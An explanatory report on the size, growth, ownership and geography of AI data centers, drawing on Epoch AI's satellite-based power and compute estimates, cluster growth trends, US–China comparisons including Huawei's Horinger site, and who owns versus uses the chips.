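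Checking several sources against one another reduces the risk of error. For Abilene, Epoch used six sources, including reported capacities and its own cooling and chip models. The resulting estimates of each building's facility power ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. Across eight buildings, the range would be 1.1 to 1.5 GW.

Epoch's corresponding estimate for IT power was 103 MW per building. In September 2026, Oracle put the six finished buildings at 618 MW, or 103 MW each. But Crusoe, the site's developer, had already reported the same number, so the match shows that Epoch was right to trust Crusoe but is a weaker test of the cooling model.

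The cooling model gave a badly wrong estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Epoch's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the error because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might not notice a similar mistake that made a building look only 50% too large. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, updated in July 2026, puts the first building at 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the mistaken figure, and no longer lists the cooling model among its evidence.

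Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, and Epoch's model does not cover their cooling system. One such building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips, but Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

A Federation of American Scientists report calls Epoch's approach rigorous and innovative, but objects that the published method "does not detail how specifically to analyze the imagery itself". Its author had annotated satellite images for Epoch's project. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch's documentation addresses part of this objection. It includes the formulas, the resolution needed to count fans, and annotated images of the three telltale features. The entries for individual sites give dated observations and link to the calculations.

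The documentation has much less on how to identify the type of cooling. In its Abilene example, Epoch identifies a row of units with 24 fans each as air-cooled chillers from "prior knowledge of how cooling equipment looks". An outsider can therefore repeat the arithmetic but would struggle to check the judgment that went wrong in Wisconsin. The Federation's own guide is more helpful. It describes cooling towers as having a few very large fans, and air-cooled chillers as box-shaped, with grids of small fans that are generally distinct only at resolutions finer than 30 centimeters.

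### How much of the world's AI compute the data centers cover

Epoch calculates coverage by dividing the compute at the sites it tracks by its estimate of the world's total AI compute. The table's July 2026 figures come from Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*; the others are from Epoch.

| Date | Sites | Estimated coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 4, 2025 | 13 | about 15% |
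| July 2026 | more than 60 | about 27% |
| September 16, 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 3, 2026 | 99 (count from late November) | 46% |

Coverage rose surprisingly fast between July and September. It grew by 63%, while the number of sites grew by at most 43%, even though chipmakers kept adding to the world total. The new sites may have been unusually big, or Epoch may have revised its estimates of older sites or of the world total.

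The 90% confidence interval for the December figure is wide, 30% to 79%, because both numbers in the division are estimates. Epoch is probably missing many data centers below 100 MW, which get less news coverage and are harder to spot from above but could add up to a significant amount of compute.

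## How large have AI computing sites become, and who controls them?

Between 2019 and March 2025, the performance of the leading AI clusters grew about 2.5-fold a year, doubling roughly every nine months. Pilz and colleagues fitted this trend to 57 clusters that ranked among the ten fastest in 16-bit arithmetic when they began operating. The number of chips per cluster and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, contributing about equally to the increase.

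| Measure | Growth per year | Summit, June 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Extrapolated to June 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 2.5× | 3.46 × 10^18 | 1.98 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^22 |
| AI chips | 1.6× | 28,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Power, including cooling | 2.0× | 13 MW | 300 MW | 9 GW |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | 1.9× | $200 million | $7 billion | $200 billion |

Colossus was 57 times as fast as Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019. That is about a doubling each year, slower than the trend of 2.5-fold a year, probably because Summit was unusually large for its time. The trend therefore describes the leading group better than the record-holder.

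Rising spending explains much of the growth. Governments mostly paid for the machines that led the Top500 list, and the top machine's performance in 64-bit arithmetic grew only 1.45-fold a year between 1994 and 2023. Among the AI clusters, the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold.

The last column of the table extends each trend forward from Colossus. Pilz and colleagues thought the chips and the money were attainable. Two million chips would be 1–27% of a year's production by 2030, and OpenAI had announced plans to spend up to $500 billion over four years on its Stargate project. They expected power to be the main obstacle, since the 9 GW needed is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, more than any existing industrial site uses. Developers might respond by splitting a training run across several sites, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI have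 reportedly done.

### How the extrapolation compares with 2026

For June 2026, the same method gave a leading cluster with 500,000 H100e, 300,000 chips, 600 MW of power and $14 billion of hardware. The actual leader, a Memphis site owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had more than twice that computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts it at 1,112,000 H100e on June 15, and SpaceXAI's stock market filing implies about 440,000 chips.

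These figures need some adjustment before they are comparable. The 600 MW includes cooling, whereas Epoch lists Colossus 2 at 946 MW of IT power, or about 1.3 GW with cooling at Epoch's default PUE. The listed cost of $35.8 billion includes the building, and the hardware alone would cost about $25 billion at Epoch's standard rate. The compute figures are more comparable because the 16-bit and 8-bit versions of H100e are nearly equal for these chips. But Epoch's site list can group nearby buildings that share no network, while the cluster dataset was meant to count single systems, so part of the excess may come from this difference in definition.

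Pilz and colleagues also used a growth rate that included public machines. The 2.7-fold rate for companies would have given about 690,000 H100e, still too low. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted a new trend to the largest single site at each point since August 2024 and found 3.3-fold growth a year, or a doubling every seven months. The fit uses only about ten record-setting sites. When Epoch randomly varied their sizes and dates to reflect likely errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold. Growth may well have sped up, but that range still includes the older rate of 2.5.

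The record for power at a single site has grown more slowly than the record for compute. Epoch AI found in September that it had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. The two trends imply that compute per watt at the largest sites grows about 40% a year, in line with the higher of the estimates for growth in chip efficiency.

In Li's comparison, the world's 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, somewhat more slowly than the largest site. In January 2026, The Decoder reported a world total of over 15 million H100e. By June, Epoch AI counted 20.2 million sold through the end of 2025. Both figures cover chips sold by about the same date, so the difference probably reflects late-2025 sales and revised estimates. Colossus 2, at its June size, equaled about 5.5% of the larger total.

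### The largest sites in November 2026

At the end of November, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first by both power and compute:

| Site | Chip owner | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
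| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |

The largest site by power can differ from the largest by compute, because New Carlisle's Trainium2 chips provide little compute per megawatt. A few days earlier, Epoch AI's list of 96 sites, with 15.1 GW of IT power, still put Colossus 2 at 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e, so New Carlisle led by power and Colossus 2 by compute. The five sites in the table account for 28% of the later list's 15.7 GW.

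Epoch's estimates for a site can also fall. In June it estimated that Prometheus had 760,000 H100e as of late May. Prometheus then dropped out of the top five in the earlier November list, although the fifth-place site had only 637,000, and within days its estimate was back up to 770,000. A site's rank may therefore change because of new evidence as well as new buildings.

Owners plan much larger sites for 2028. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects 2,263 MW of IT power at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin by the second quarter of that year. That figure excludes cooling and is already slightly more than the 2 GW that Pilz and colleagues extrapolated for June 2028. None of the planned sites in Epoch's ranking comes close to the 9 GW extrapolated for 2030.

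Some of Epoch's past projections were too early. In November 2025, Epoch expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026 and Abilene to do so in July. Judging by Epoch's later timelines, Colossus 2 reached that level around June and Abilene around November. In June 2026, Epoch projected that a site in Cedar Rapids that the developer QTS is building would have about 990,000 H100e by mid-November. That would have made it one of the five largest sites, but it was not on that list at the end of November.

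### Companies and governments

Companies owned less than 40% of the computing performance in the cluster dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%, with the rest in mixed ownership. The most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth of Colossus's estimated cost. El Capitan has 22% of Colossus's performance. Governments also tend to build a few machines for research, while a large technology company may build dozens to serve its users.

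Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset's low coverage could make such shares misleading, but they consider the sector result reliable because the shift is large and appears throughout the data. They add that companies publish less about their machines than governments do, so the true company share is probably higher.

This argument is convincing for 2025, but less so for the size of the change since 2019. If companies have become more willing to publicize their clusters, as xAI did with Colossus, some of their apparent gain would come from better reporting. The dataset can't separate better reporting from real gains. Still, the cost gap makes it hard to believe that reporting explains most of the shift.

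### The United States and China

The United States had about 75% of the cluster performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. At the start of 2019, the shares were 70% and 20%. China's share appeared to reach 40% in early 2022, but Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether that rise was real or came from gaps in the data.

The size of the US lead over China depends on the number format used to measure performance. In 16-bit operations, the US clusters had 4.8 times the performance of the Chinese ones. In H100 equivalents (H100e), the totals were 850,000 for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union, so the US total was 7.7 times China's. The gap is wider in H100e probably because more Chinese chips gain no speed from 8-bit numbers.

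To check the country shares, Pilz and colleagues compared their Chinese data with the market research firm IDC's estimates of all 16-bit compute in China. Their dataset contained 10–20% of IDC's total in every year from 2020 to 2024, about the same as its coverage elsewhere, so Chinese secrecy alone probably doesn't explain China's small share. But the size of the US lead is uncertain by about a factor of two. If the dataset covers 10–20% of US compute, the US had 6 to 13 times as much at the end of 2024 as IDC estimated for China.

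Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, a later tally of 482 clusters from the same dataset, gives the United States 77.6% of compute power and China 10.8%. It shows that China's share can change by several percentage points depending on which clusters are counted, but it is not independent evidence.

The newer site list also has far more sites in the United States, including 15 in Texas, than abroad. This is partly because Epoch AI gave priority to the United States when it looked for sites. It says it may have missed a large site abroad, and it has since set a lower size threshold for foreign sites to balance the list.

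Somala and Bye estimated in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (September 2026) that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. This overstates the gap in total compute between the US and China, because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips. They have bought versions designed for the Chinese market, and Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that smugglers may have brought more than 100,000 AI chips into China in one year.

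### Huawei's Horinger site

A Huawei data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of this gap. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it has about 7% of Colossus 2's compute.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because its roofs have too few cooling towers for dense AI servers. In the other two zones they found four apparently complete buildings with heavy cooling, with a combined IT capacity of 286 MW according to Epoch's cooling model. Three of the buildings were probably running by August, since some of their fans had colored "ghosts" in satellite images. These appear when a fan moves while the satellite is taking the picture.

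Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists lower operating figures, with 170 MW in use in November and 216 MW expected once the fourth building opens in December. Epoch expects 216 MW rather than 286 MW because only about 76% of the server racks in the surrounding district are reportedly occupied, and it applies that rate to the buildings.

Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's estimated chip sales, with a four-month delay between sale and installation, to infer which chips were inside. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, for a total of 81,000 H100e (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). The 7% is this total divided by Colossus 2's 1,112,000 H100e. Divided by the figure from the end of November, it would be about 5.5%, or 2–10% across the interval.

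Horinger also gets only about 480 H100e from each megawatt, less than half as much as Colossus 2. China has plenty of energy, so this inefficiency is less of an obstacle than the supply of chips. US export controls limit China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

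It is less clear whether Horinger is typical of China's largest sites. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye concluded that only two other Chinese sites, VNET's at Bayin Ulanqab and Huawei's at Wuhu, were likely to match or slightly exceed it. But Epoch's own June data put Alibaba's Zhangbei site at about 130,000 H100e. Either Epoch has since lowered that estimate, or the ranking is wrong.

A bigger challenge to the ranking is a Tom's Hardware report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has powered up a 1 GW data center using only Chinese chips. At Horinger's efficiency, 1 GW of IT power would support about 480,000 H100e, six times Horinger's total. Using that much power would take about 630,000 910Cs, more than two-thirds of all those Huawei had sold by March 2026. The 1 GW figure is therefore more likely to be the site's eventual capacity than its current use, unless the site relies heavily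 on newer or non-Huawei chips.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). Epoch rates the Ascend 950 at about half an H100, so the chips would add around 80,000 H100e, roughly the same as the Horinger site. The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

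Five companies dominate the sites that Epoch tracks. Adding up the site entries in Epoch AI's June data gives these approximate totals for the end of March 2026:

| Chip owner | H100e at tracked sites |
| --- | --- |
| Google | 940,000 |
| Amazon | 900,000 |
| Microsoft | 840,000 |
| Meta | 660,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 560,000 |

Together they had about 3.9 million H100e, three-quarters of the 5.2 million operating at all tracked sites. Google had the largest total, even though it had none of the five largest sites in November, because it had spread its chips over eleven locations. Its lead over Amazon and Microsoft is too small to be meaningful given the errors in the estimates.

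The five companies' share of the world's compute could be quite different from their share at the tracked sites, which had only about a quarter of global capacity in March. Epoch looked for the largest sites first, so its data overrepresents companies that build huge sites compared with those that spread their chips among many small buildings.

A company can also use chips it doesn't own. Anthropic was the only listed user at four sites in the June data: Amazon's New Carlisle, Madison and Ridgeland, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 1. These sites had about 1.35 million H100e in mid-June, more than any of the five owners had at its tracked sites in March, but Anthropic owned none of the chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) records that Anthropic signed an agreement in May to use all of that site's capacity. SpaceXAI, which develops competing models, still owns the hardware.

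The country where a site stands may have little control over it. In Epoch's June data, G42, an Emirati company, owns the chips at a planned Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, but OpenAI is the user. The same data list no owner or user for DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, which had 473 MW of IT power in November. A country's share of hosted compute can therefore include chips that foreign companies own or rent. Pilz and colleagues make the same point about their country shares, since customers elsewhere can use many of the clusters through cloud services.

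### Academic access and government oversight

Pilz and colleagues have two concerns about the shift to company ownership. The first is that academics will lose access to the computing they need to study advanced AI. Researchers can rent chips from cloud companies, but renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, is often too expensive for a university, so they work with smaller models. Pilz and colleagues cite research that found academic institutions' share of large machine learning models had fallen from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. They regard this as a loss partly because academics have scrutinized AI independently.

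They also worry that governments will know too little about AI development, because companies disclose less about their work than public laboratories do. A government may not know how much AI compute its own country has. They suggest governments could require companies to report their total capacity and the performance of their largest clusters. Governments could also gather intelligence on other countries' compute, which might help them verify a future international agreement on AI.

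The Colossus 1 agreement suggests that such reports should cover users as well as owners. In May 2026 the site's whole capacity went to another AI developer, but its chips and owner stayed the same, so a register of hardware alone would not have shown the change.
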